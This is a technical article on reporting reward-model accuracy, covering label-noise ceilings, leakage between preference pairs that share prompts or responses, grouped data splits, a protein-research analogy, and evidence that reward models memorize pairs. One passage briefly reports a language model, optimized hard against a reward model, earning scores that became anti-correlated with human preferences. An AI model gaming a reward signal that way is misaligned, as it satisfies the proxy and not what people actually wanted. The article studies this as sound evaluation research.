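# Reporting the accuracy of reward models: held-out splits, leakage between pairs, and confidence intervals

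## What a reward model's accuracy measures

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and developers train it to give preferred responses higher scores. They need such a model because nobody has a formula for a good answer, and people cannot read and grade every response that a language model produces during training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices between responses, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores in place of human judgments. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, describes the usual method, which is to take a copy of a language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on labelled preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the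 original language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers can also use a reward model without further training the language model, by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, picked one of two possible replies at each turn, and continued from the reply they picked. A typical conversation produced about four pairs. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed each labeler between four and nine responses to rank. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs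 for four responses and 36 for nine. Labels can also come from correctness checks or the judgments of other language models, both of which *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists as sources of preference data.

### From scores to a percentage

Most reward models rest on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

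P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the loss −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected response scores further above the chosen one. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores to a convenient zero point after training.

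Pairwise accuracy, a cruder measure than the loss, is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts each pair as 1 if the chosen response scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and one half if the scores are equal, then takes the average. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%. The half point for ties matters because a broken model that gives every response the same score gets 50% with it and 0% without it.

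A tie between scores differs from a tie in the human judgment, and many test sets contain no human ties. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops every comparison in which the voter declared a tie. The Anthropic team kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Both choices are defensible, but they remove close calls, so accuracy on the remaining pairs will usually be higher than accuracy on everything that people were asked to compare. Some papers, such as *RMGAP* (2026), also report best-of-four accuracy, where the model succeeds only if it scores the one chosen response above three rejected ones. Chance is then 25%, so the figure does not belong in the same column as pairwise accuracy.

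Accuracy also ignores the size of the score difference. A chosen response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 5. The Anthropic team separately checked calibration, which is whether a difference of 2, for example, corresponds to an 88% preference. Their models followed the logistic curve closely when trained on helpfulness data alone, but were slightly under-confident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

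### Accuracy on what?

A reward model's accuracy is an average over pairs, so its meaning depends on the population those pairs come from. "The reward model is 72% accurate" could mean at least four things, depending on whether the test used new prompts, new annotators, responses from a new language model, or only new pairings.

MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences, has 10,461 pairs but only 5,323 distinct prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) filtered out long texts, shuffled the remaining 9,846 rows and set 2,000 aside as a test set. Because there are nearly two pairs per prompt, shuffling rows leaves many test pairs that share a prompt with a training pair. The resulting accuracy largely measures performance on new pairs from known prompts. Ouyang and colleagues instead divided their prompts by customer, so that no customer in the test set had contributed to training. That test is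 harder and more relevant to a product that will serve new customers.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also tested reward models on new annotators, by sorting the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% (± 0.4) on labelers from the training groups and 69.6% (± 0.9) on the group left out. The loss of about three points is modest, but all these labelers worked on the same project with the same instructions, and a different population of users could differ from them by more.

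A reward model's accuracy can fall more on new kinds of text than on judgments from new labelers. The reward models in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were trained on summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, the smaller model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the larger one 66.5%, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The larger model therefore transferred about as well as this comparison can show. Moving to news articles changes both the prompts and the responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tests unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately, against a baseline accuracy of 72.3% when both are familiar.

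Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs does not show how well a reward model judges the unfamiliar responses that RLHF produces. As the language model learns to earn higher scores, its responses drift away from the ones the reward model trained on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to monitor this drift. The Anthropic team found that accuracy falls when both responses in a pair already score highly, and RLHF makes such pairs more common. In the summarization experiments, optimizing a language model hard enough against a reward model eventually made the scores anti-correlated with what people preferred.

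Frick and colleagues argue that the only test that ultimately matters is whether a reward model leads to a good language model after RLHF. They also report that, among the top reward models of 2024, higher RewardBench scores had come to correlate with worse language models downstream. Pairwise accuracy is still used as a proxy because running RLHF for every candidate is slow and expensive. Whoever reports it has to decide what it is a proxy for before computing anything, and say so. If the claim is about new prompts, whole prompts must stay out of training (a grouped split), and the confidence interval must reflect the number of prompts in the test. If the claim is about new annotators, the split and the interval must treat annotators the same way.

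### How noisy labels limit the figure

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that the reward model finds it with probability a, and that a share e of the labels is flipped at random. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a true accuracy of a = 0.90 and a label error rate of e = 0.25, the measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Even a perfect model would measure only 0.75. Label noise also shrinks the measured gap between models. The formula rearranges to e + a(1 − 2e), so at e = 0.25 a true gap of four points shrinks to two.

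Nobody observes e directly. What researchers publish is agreement, the rate P at which two annotators choose the same response. If both annotators err independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so P = (1 − e)² + e². Solving for the accuracy of a perfect model against one annotator's labels gives

1 − e = (1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2

Published agreement rates differ in who made the comparisons and what they compared. *TaP* (2025) uses human annotators on 300 sampled pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses three experts on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days, so its rate measures people's agreement with themselves. The last column below applies the formula to each rate.

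| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Perfect model against single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Labelers with each other | 72% | 83% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% | 87% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | – (two different groups) |
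| *TaP*, 2025 | Annotators with each other | almost 80% | about 89% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026 | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 83% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | The same people, three days apart | 68.0% | 80% |

The gap between the last two columns matters because, under random flips, a reward model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree. Two annotators disagree when either one makes a mistake, while a perfect model is marked wrong only when the label is wrong. A reward model that matches the agreement rate is therefore about as accurate as one annotator and can still improve. The summarization data supports this. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so a model that learns the common view can beat a typical individual. The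 agreement rate is still commonly treated as the ceiling. The paper on research reports, whose model reaches 65.68% on held-out pairs, calls 71.4% a practical upper bound and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs, which doesn't follow if the labels are flipped at random.

Lambert and colleagues similarly put the accuracy ceiling of older preference test sets between 60% and 70%, yet several open models in their results average 74% to 75% over four such sets. One of the four sets is small and cleaner than the others, and it raises the average, so these results only suggest that the ceiling is higher.

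Real label flips are concentrated on close pairs, which the random-flip model does not account for. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. In the three-day repeat, people who had originally called a response only slightly better preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with no label errors and a model that is always right, and the other half have coin-flip labels and a model that is right 80% of the time. The averages are again a = 0.90 and e = 0.25, but the measured accuracy is 0.75 instead of the 0.70 that random flips would give. A "true" accuracy recovered by inverting the formula is therefore only a rough estimate.

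Some labeling errors also appear in both the training and test sets. The Anthropic team noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model can learn this preference, and its predictions are then counted as correct when they match the same mistake in the test labels.

Some disagreement between annotators is not error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of MultiPref pairs as cases where the annotators' preferences diverge. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the same dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair on a scale that allowed ties. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Averaging more labels from one group will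 not remove that difference. Those pairs may have a right answer only for each group, not the single one the formula assumes, so an accuracy figure is incomplete without a description of the annotators.

### Eighteen pairs

Even with perfect labels, the percentage can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses to each of three prompts from A (best) to D (worst). Each ranking gives six pairs, so the dataset has eighteen rows, but they come from only twelve responses and three prompts.

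If we shuffle the eighteen rows and hold out six for testing, there are 18,564 possible test sets, and only three of them consist of all the pairs from one prompt. In every other test set, each pair has at least one other pair from the same prompt in the training data. For example, the test set might contain A against C for the first prompt, while the training data contains A over B and B over C. The model has then already learned to score that A high and that C low, so it will probably get the test pair right, whether or not it has learned anything that would help with a fourth prompt.

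Holding out the third prompt completely solves that problem, but its six rows still depend on each other because they compare the same four responses. If the model's only mistake is to give the best response, A, the lowest score, it gets all three of A's comparisons wrong and its accuracy drops to 50%. The six rows carry much less information than six unrelated ones would. The dependence can also make a model look better than it is. A model that scores at random is equally likely to put the four responses in any of 24 orders, and four of those orders get at least five of the six pairs right, a chance of 1 in 6. For six independent coin tosses, the chance of getting at least five right would be 7 in 64, or about 1 in 9. An interval that treats the rows as independent will therefore be too narrow.

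Finally, a developer might try ten reward models on those six pairs and keep the best. If all ten score at random, independently of one another, the chance that at least one gets five or more pairs right is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. Unless the developer then tests the chosen model on a confirmation set, which stays unused until the choice is final, they will most likely report an accuracy of 83% or better for a model whose expected accuracy on the next prompt is 50%.

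## Splitting the data when pairs share prompts or responses

A random shuffle treats every row of a preference dataset as a separate item, even when several rows came from the same ranking. In most files, a row holds only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no field showing which rows share a ranking. Whoever splits the data has to work out which rows are related first.

### How rows come to be related

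Pairs usually share prompts or responses because they come from rankings. Ranking nine responses to a prompt gives 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Related rows also arise in several other ways, and matching on the full prompt text finds only some of these rows.

| How the rows arise | What they share | What to link them by |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler ranks K responses | The prompt, and each response in K − 1 pairs | Prompt text |
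| A worker compares replies at several turns of one chat | The opening of the chat | Conversation ID, or the first user message |
| A developer stores each pair in both orders | Everything | Prompt text |
| A developer edits a response to make further pairs | Most of one response | ID of the original response |
| A developer puts one question under several system prompts, documents or user profiles | The question, sometimes the responses | The question without its context |
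| Several annotators judge one pair, with a row for each | The prompt and both responses | Prompt text |
| One dataset repackages another | Prompts, responses or both | Prompt and response text across all datasets |

Conversations can leak test data into training even when no two prompts match. Anthropic's chats continued from the reply the worker picked, so the prompt of a later pair contains the preferred reply from an earlier one. If the earlier pair is in the test set and the later one is in the training set, the training text includes the reply preferred in the test pair. A reward model may not use this information, but checking for identical prompts would not detect the overlap.

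Mirrored rows, which store a pair once as A against B and once as B against A, are a cruder source of leakage. After a random 80/20 split of the rows, the mirror image of a test row has an 80% chance of being in the training set. Mirroring has legitimate uses. For example, *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mirrored the data for a small logistic regression that helped set the target probabilities for its reward models. But a reward model that scores each response separately gains nothing from mirroring, because swapping the responses only flips the sign of the score difference.

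Editing responses can produce many rows from few prompts. The same researchers lengthened responses, cut them to about 55% of their length, added positive or negative framing, or wrapped them in headings and block quotes, to see how much the scores would move. One of their two sets of edits has 21,360 rows from 1,720 prompts. Anyone who adds such rows to a training set should split the data before making the edits, so that every edited version stays on the same side of the split as its original.

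### Four responses per prompt

Take a large dataset in which every prompt has six pairs from responses ranked A to D, like the three prompts in the eighteen-pair example. A developer shuffles the rows, sends 80% to training and keeps 20% for the test. Suppose the pair A–B lands in the test set. Its prompt is absent from training only if the other five pairs all landed in the test set too, so

P(prompt in training) = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.99968

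or 99.97%. (The calculation treats the five rows as independent, which is very nearly right when the dataset is large.)

Response A appears in two other pairs, A–C and A–D. It is in training unless both of them went to the test set, which gives 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The same holds for B, through B–C and B–D, and since these are different rows the probabilities multiply:

P(both responses in training) = 0.96² = 0.9216

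So about 92% of test pairs consist of two responses that the model has trained on. Another 7.7% contain one such response, and 0.16% contain none.

Some test labels can also be deduced from the training labels. The two pairs that together imply A over C, A over B and B over C, are both in training with probability 0.64. The same is true of the two pairs that imply B over D through C. A over D can be deduced through B, through C, or through B and then C, and the training set contains every pair needed for at least one of these routes 89% of the time. The order of two neighbours in the ranking can never be deduced from other pairs, because no response lies between them. Averaged over the six pairs, 36% of test labels can be deduced without reading any responses.

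With three ranked responses instead of four, the two main figures would fall to 96% and 64%, while with nine both would exceed 99.99%. A larger training share also increases the overlap. With four responses and a 90/10 split, both responses are in training for 98% of test pairs. Ten-fold cross-validation on rows has the same overlap in every fold, because each fold is a 90/10 split.

These probabilities matter because reward models seem to retain specific information about the responses in their training data, as OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, suggests. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates. They therefore put all comparisons from one prompt into the same batch, so that the model processed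 each response only once. This stopped the overfitting and improved validation accuracy. Because batching affects only how the model trains, the team also split the data by customer to keep test prompts out of training.

### Making a grouped split

Making a grouped split that covers every kind of relation takes five steps.

1. Normalise a copy of every prompt and response, so that trivial differences do not hide a match. For prompts, Lin and colleagues apply Unicode NFKC normalisation, which maps variants such as full-width letters to one standard form. They then convert the text to lower case, collapse runs of whitespace and trim the ends. The model still trains on the original text.
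2. Link any two rows that have a normalised prompt or a normalised response in common, counting rejected responses as well as chosen ones. Add links by conversation, original response or question where the dataset needs them.
3. Find the connected components, which are the sets of rows that one can reach from each other by following links. The standard union-find algorithm does this quickly even for millions of rows.
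4. Assign whole components at random to training, validation and test until each partition has about its intended share of rows.
5. In the final files, count how many prompts, responses and conversations occur in more than one partition. The count must be zero.

Components are necessary because two rows can be linked through a third. Suppose row 1 compares responses A and B to one prompt, row 2 compares C and D to the same prompt, and row 3 compares A and E to a reworded version of it. Rows 2 and 3 have no text in common, but row 1 shares text with both. If rows 2 and 3 went to different partitions, row 1 would cause leakage whichever partition it was in.

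The final count catches mistakes made around the split. Assigning whole components should guarantee a zero, but someone may mirror or edit rows afterwards and shuffle again, load last month's test file, or normalise the text differently in two scripts. Any of these can undo the grouping without producing an error message.

It makes sense to match loosely when linking related rows, because a missed link does much more harm than a false one. A missed link lets related rows end up on both sides of the split. A false link, say between two unrelated coding prompts that differ only in capital letters, keeps both prompts on the same side, which does almost no harm.

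Stock responses are an important exception. Thousands of unrelated prompts can share a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and linking on it would join them into a component too large to assign to any split. Developers can keep a list of stock responses, ignore them when linking pairs, and report how many appear in more than one split. This should be fairly safe, because whether a refusal is preferred depends on the prompt, and the model ought to learn in general when refusals are preferred. Developers should check the size of the largest component in any case. If it holds a tenth of the data, something trivial is probably connecting it.

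As a dataset grows, a new row can connect a component in the training set to one in the test set, for example by pairing an old test response with an old training response. The simplest policy is to discard the new row and leave the test set as it is.

When components are small, a grouped split throws away no data, but the test set contains fewer separate examples. For instance, 2,000 test pairs from rankings of four responses represent only about 333 prompts, and the confidence interval has to reflect that. The accuracy will usually also be lower than under a row-level split, because the test pairs no longer share prompts or responses with the training pairs.

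### Grouping by annotator, dataset or generating model

To measure a reward model's accuracy on new annotators, sources or language models, researchers need to split the data by that unit instead of by prompt, which can mean losing a lot of data.

OpenAI's split by customer was easy to make because each customer prompt belonged to exactly one customer. Ouyang and colleagues capped each customer at 200 prompts, which kept any one customer from dominating a partition. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. Splitting by customer alone could leave such prompts in different partitions, because two customers can paste in the same template.

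Annotators are harder to separate because several of them often judge the same pair. In MultiPref, each pair has four annotations from a pool of 227 people, and the standard label is their majority vote. If annotators were assigned to pairs at random and a developer holds out a fifth of them, 41% of pairs (0.8⁴) would have no held-out annotators. Only 0.16% (0.2⁴), or about 17 of the 10,461 pairs, would be judged entirely by held-out annotators. The other 59% would have labels that combine votes from both groups, so they couldn't be used in either the training set or the test set.

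Using the individual annotations instead of the majority vote avoids much of this problem. The developer holds out a fifth of the annotators and a fifth of the prompts, trains on the remaining annotators' labels for the remaining prompts, and tests on the held-out annotators' labels for the held-out prompts. This puts 64% of the annotations in the training set and 4%, or about 1,700, in the test set, leaving 32% unused. A test set of that size is workable, though each annotation is noisier than a majority vote.

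A cheaper option is to recruit new people only for the test. OpenAI did this for its finished language model, InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced no training data preferred its responses to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the training labelers did. They called the experiment preliminary, and it is also not very sensitive. The largest InstructGPT model won about 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, so moderate differences in taste would hardly change the winner. The loss of about three points that OpenAI's reward models showed on new labelers is more informative about accuracy.

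Holding out a whole source dataset tests whether a reward model works on a different kind of data. But there are few datasets, and some are related. Lin and colleagues set aside 24,806 pairs from four datasets, but two of the four are versions of UltraFeedback, a large public collection, and together they supply 89% of the pairs. The other two are HelpSteer and its successor. Leaving out one version of UltraFeedback while training on the other would test very little. Leaving out both would remove most of the data and still test the model on only one unfamiliar source. A developer with six unrelated datasets could leave out each in turn and report all six accuracies, which is more useful than reporting an average.

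The data should be split by generating model if the reward model will score responses from a language model that did not exist when people labelled the data, which is close to what happens in RLHF. The drawback is that the two responses in a pair often come from different models, so many pairs will include one held-out model and one training model. Ten models paired equally often give 45 combinations. If a developer holds out two of the models, 28 combinations (62%) remain for training, 16 (36%) pair a held-out model with a training model, and only one (2%) pairs the two held-out models. The 16 mixed combinations can still be used for testing, but they are easier than pairs of two new models, so their accuracy should be reported separately.

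### The same problem in protein research

Biologists had this problem well before reward models became common. Many programs that predict whether two proteins bind learn from lists of protein pairs in which the same protein can occur many times. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, criticised how researchers tested such programs. Li and Ilie (2017), in *SPRINT*, describe the resulting scheme, which sorts test pairs into three classes. In class C1 both proteins also appear in the training data, in C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does. Nearly all earlier cross-validation had used C1 pairs, but only 19.2% of the pairs in a large database of human protein interactions were C1.

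The effect on measured performance was large. Protein researchers usually report AUC, the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen interacting pair above a randomly chosen non-interacting one, so 0.5 is chance. In *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Zubek, Tatjewski and colleagues (2015) summarise the earlier finding as a fall from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when the split separates individual proteins instead of pairs. (They call this a split "on the component level", where a component is one protein, not a connected set of rows.) The table shows figures for one method on Park and Marcotte's yeast data, taken from *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, next to the shares from the K = 4 calculation.

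| Members of the test pair seen in training | Share of human protein pairs | AUC of one method on yeast | Share of preference test pairs, K = 4, 80/20 row-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (C1) | 19.2% | 0.82 | 92.2% |
| One (C2) | 49.2% | 0.62 | 7.7% |
| Neither (C3) | 31.6% | 0.61 | 0.2% |

In that example, performance drops almost as much when one protein in the pair is missing from the training data as when both are. Ordinary cross-validation gave 0.82, the same as C1, so it did not reveal this drop.

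Leakage can also change how methods rank. On Park and Marcotte's human data, Li and Ilie found that two machine-learning programs came close to their own program, SPRINT, in the C1 test, but both fell behind an older program without machine learning in the C2 and C3 tests. SPRINT came first, a result Li and Ilie had an interest in, but the change in ranking among the other programs does not depend on it.

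How much a model gains from having seen a protein in training depends on whether its inputs let it recognise that protein. *Pitfalls of machine learning models for protein–protein interaction networks* (Lannelongue and Inouye, 2024) compared a neural network that reads protein sequences with simpler models that receive only measures of similarity between the two proteins, such as whether they occur in the same part of the cell. The network's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.75 when it had seen both proteins in training and 0.62 when it had seen neither (chance was 0.5 on the test set). The simpler models did equally well in both cases. A reward model reads the full text of each response, so it is more like the network than like the simpler models.

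The analogy holds for the basic mechanism. Proteins differ in how readily they bind to other proteins. In Lannelongue and Inouye's data, the best-connected fifth of proteins took part in 94% of the interactions but 37% of randomly drawn non-interacting pairs. A program can therefore score well by memorizing which proteins interact often, without learning what makes two particular proteins fit. Zubek and colleagues call the general tendency to bind "reactivity" and the fit between two proteins "compatibility". A reward model can likewise memorize that a certain response tends to win.

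Preference pairs, though, have no equivalent of compatibility. A program can learn a lot about two proteins without learning whether they bind, but a reward model that has learned how good responses A and B are can already compare them. A response seen in training could therefore leak more than a protein seen in training does. One remedy from biology is unavailable for the same reason. Zubek and colleagues gave every protein as many non-interacting partners as interacting ones, so that reactivity would be useless for prediction. Making each response win as often as it loses would remove the differences in quality that the reward model is supposed to learn.

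The analogy also leaves out the prompt. A pair of new responses to a prompt seen in training counts as C3 if we look only at the responses, but the model may have already learned what people wanted from that prompt. Preference data should therefore be split so that training and test pairs share neither prompts nor responses.

Protein interaction predictors and reward models are also used differently. Someone who wants to map all human protein interactions will ask about many pairs whose members are already in the training data, so C1 accuracy is relevant to part of that work. In RLHF the language model writes new responses, and hardly any will match the training data word for word. Prompts may recur if the developer uses the same collection to train the reward model and to run RLHF. In the table, 92% of test pairs belong to a class that RLHF almost never produces, so the test is a poor match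 for how the reward model is used.

Preference data is easier to split than data on pairs of proteins. Preference pairs mostly form small groups around a prompt, and a whole group can go to one side of the split without discarding any pairs. In a protein dataset, well-studied proteins connect most of the data into one component, so assigning whole components would not work. Zubek and colleagues instead chose a set of proteins for each test fold, tested on pairs with both members in the set, trained on pairs with neither, and dropped the rest. If proteins were paired at random, holding out a fifth of them this way would discard about a third of all pairs.

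However, the size of the drop for reward models has to be measured on reward models and can't be inferred from the protein results. AUC on protein pairs isn't comparable to accuracy on preference pairs, the tasks differ, and some of the low protein scores may have other causes. Zubek and colleagues reimplemented a method that its inventor had reported at a precision of 0.87 and got 0.59 on unseen proteins, but they note that their small dataset may have been partly responsible.

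### What recent splits keep apart

*ResponseRank* uses a new random split of MultiPref for each of 30 training runs and describes no grouping by prompt. If a prompt has n pairs, the chance that a test pair from it has at least one other pair from the same prompt in training is about 1 − 0.2ⁿ⁻¹. The 9,846 pairs come from at most 5,323 prompts. If they are spread as evenly as possible, about 73% of test pairs share a prompt with a training pair. The expected share is at least 46% however the pairs are spread. These figures use the number of pairs before ties were dropped, and ties made up about a quarter of the annotations.

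It is less clear whether responses also cross between splits. The paper gives 10,461 as the number of pairs in one place and as the number of distinct responses in another. Both can be true only if each response appears in two pairs on average. A count on the data files would settle this.

Averaging over 30 runs does not remove the effect of the overlap, because every run has it. The comparison between training methods is more reliable than the accuracy level, since all methods faced the same kind of split. The best method also beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by three points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, and that result does not depend on how MultiPref was split.

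Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, took more care over leakage but split the data by individual pair, which is too small a unit. Their method turns about 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a language model, and they compare it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Because the two methods and the evaluation draw their data independently, the researchers assign each pair to a partition using a hash of its instruction, chosen response and rejected response. A hash function converts text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, so a given pair lands in the same partition whatever the row order, random seed or later filtering. The rule also needs no pass over the whole dataset, which is convenient when one source has 26.8 million pairs.

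Hashing the whole row keeps identical rows together but can separate rows with the same prompt, because changing a response or swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the hash. The hash scatters six pairs from one ranking just as a shuffle would, so all the probabilities for K = 4 apply. Hashing only the normalised prompt would keep these pairs together and be just as convenient. If rows are also linked through responses or conversations, the developer can hash an identifier for the component instead.

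The effect of this choice on Krishnan and colleagues' results depends on the dataset. DPO used about 1,000 training pairs, so for the source with 26.8 million pairs, the chance that it trained on any particular pair related to a test pair is about 0.004%. The smallest dataset has 1,016 pairs, of which DPO could use up to 900, so the chance could be as high as 89% if any prompts repeat. Any leak would mostly help DPO, which trains on about fifty times as many pairs as the new method, so leakage is unlikely to explain the cases in which the new method won. This argument would not apply to someone who reuses the hashing rule to report a reward model's accuracy.

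Lin and colleagues went furthest towards keeping prompts apart. They started with 148,211 pairs, of which 99,926 were for training, 7,697 for validation, 15,782 for testing and 24,806 for confirmation. They then removed every confirmation pair whose normalised prompt occurred in any of the other three partitions:

| Partition that shares the prompt | Confirmation pairs affected | Prompts affected |
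|---|---|---|
| Training | 121 | 82 |
| Validation | 904 | 861 |
| Test | 1,252 | 1,193 |
| Any of the three | 2,245 | 2,108 |

This left 22,561 pairs on 12,554 prompts, a loss of 9%. Very few of the removed pairs shared a prompt with training, even though training was by far the largest partition. A plain shuffle would have produced many more such overlaps, so the original division had probably kept most training prompts together already. Many developers would not also remove the overlap with validation and test data, but doing so makes sense for a confirmation set, because choices made on those data could otherwise favour prompts that reappear in it.

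Removing overlap afterwards is a good fix when the partitions already exist, but it has drawbacks that a grouped split avoids. It discards pairs, and the removed prompts were not a random sample. They had about 1.1 confirmation pairs each, compared with 1.8 for those that stayed, probably because their other pairs had gone to other partitions. The exclusion rule also checks only for prompts that match exactly after normalisation, so a reworded prompt, or the same response under two different prompts, could still be on both sides.

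Lin and colleagues also kept pairs with the same prompt together in the later stages. They divided the confirmation data again by prompt, into 11,026 pairs for adjusting the scale of the scores and 11,535 for evaluation. They fitted the logistic regression that helped to set the training targets five times, each time leaving out a fifth of the training data by prompt, so that no pair's target came from a regression fitted to pairs with the same prompt.

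## How leakage and scoring errors distort accuracy, and how to detect them

When rows from one source example appear in both the training and test sets, the reported accuracy partly measures what the model has memorized. The size of the distortion depends on what the model can carry over from training and on how many test pairs share a source example with training pairs. Scoring errors can distort accuracy just as much, and a grouped split does not correct them.

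### What a model can carry over from training

A mirrored row, which repeats a training pair with the two responses swapped, leaks the most information, because a model that has fitted the original will usually get the swapped copy right too.

Sharing a single response gives away less, because the model has a remembered score for that response but must judge the other one afresh.

When both responses in a test pair also appear in training pairs, the model's scores for them may already reflect their ranking. Suppose four responses are ranked A to D, with one of the six pairs in the test set and the other five in training. Suppose also that a model has memorized only how often each response won in training, and has learned nothing about what makes a response good. If the test pair is A–C, the model picks A, because A won both of its training comparisons and C won one of two. It also gets A–D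 and B–D right. A–B is a tie because both responses won all their training comparisons, and B–C and C–D are ties because the responses in each pair have equal win rates. Counting each tie as half correct, the model's accuracy across the six possible test pairs is 75%.

Memorized scores can also lead the model to the wrong answer. If the test set contains A–B and all of A's other pairs, the model has trained on B's wins over C and D but has seen nothing about A, so it will tend to pick B even when A is better.

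There is good evidence that reward models memorize individual pairs. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on each of two public datasets, which have about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. Each run used a different subset of the data, so that every pair was in the training set for 20 runs and held out for five. For the vast majority of pairs, the models were correct more often when they had trained on the pair. The gain was largest where the user had strongly preferred one response, which is surprising because those pairs should need memorizing least.

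The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in one respect, because Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data when validation accuracy was best after one. It also tests pairs that were themselves in the training data, which is close to the case of a mirrored row but tells us less about pairs that share only a prompt or one response. Cohere's report on its production language model, *Command A* (2025), similarly describes reward models that memorized so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data.

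### How leaked pairs move the average

If a share λ of the test pairs leaks, the reported figure is a weighted average:

observed accuracy = λ × leaked accuracy + (1 − λ) × clean accuracy

Suppose 40% of test pairs leak, and a model gets 90% of those right and 65% of the others. The observed accuracy is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75, but someone who uses the model on new prompts should expect 65%. In the earlier four-response example, 92% of test pairs had both responses in training. With that much leakage (λ = 0.92), the observed accuracy would be 88%.

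The formula gives the average accuracy but not the reason for the gap between leaked pairs and the rest. Leaked pairs may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. A prompt with only one pair can never leak through a row-level split, while a prompt with nine ranked responses, and so 36 pairs, nearly always will, and people may have ranked nine responses only for certain types of prompt. The 25-point gap in the example therefore overestimates the effect of leakage if the leaked pairs were easier to begin with, and underestimates it if they were harder.

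How much leakage can inflate a score also depends on how far the score is from its maximum. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) added several kinds of leakage to eight tabular datasets. Duplicates that appeared in both the training and test sets raised AUC by 4.8 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another, but could add little where the AUC without leakage was already close to 1. Reward models tested on human preferences usually score between 60% and 80%, so leakage could raise their accuracy substantially.

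### Leaked rows in Kirin's study

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes these errors in unusual detail. It is now in its third version because the first two had the numbers wrong. Kirin tested whether a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token, reveal which of two replies a person preferred. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which the two texts of a pair are identical up to the final reply. The language model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin left it unchanged and trained small classifiers on its hidden states.

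Version 1 reported that a linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier, picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time. A larger classifier, which Kirin calls the evaluator, reached 95.2%. Version 3, dated November 2026, reports 61.5% for the probe and 64.7% for the evaluator.

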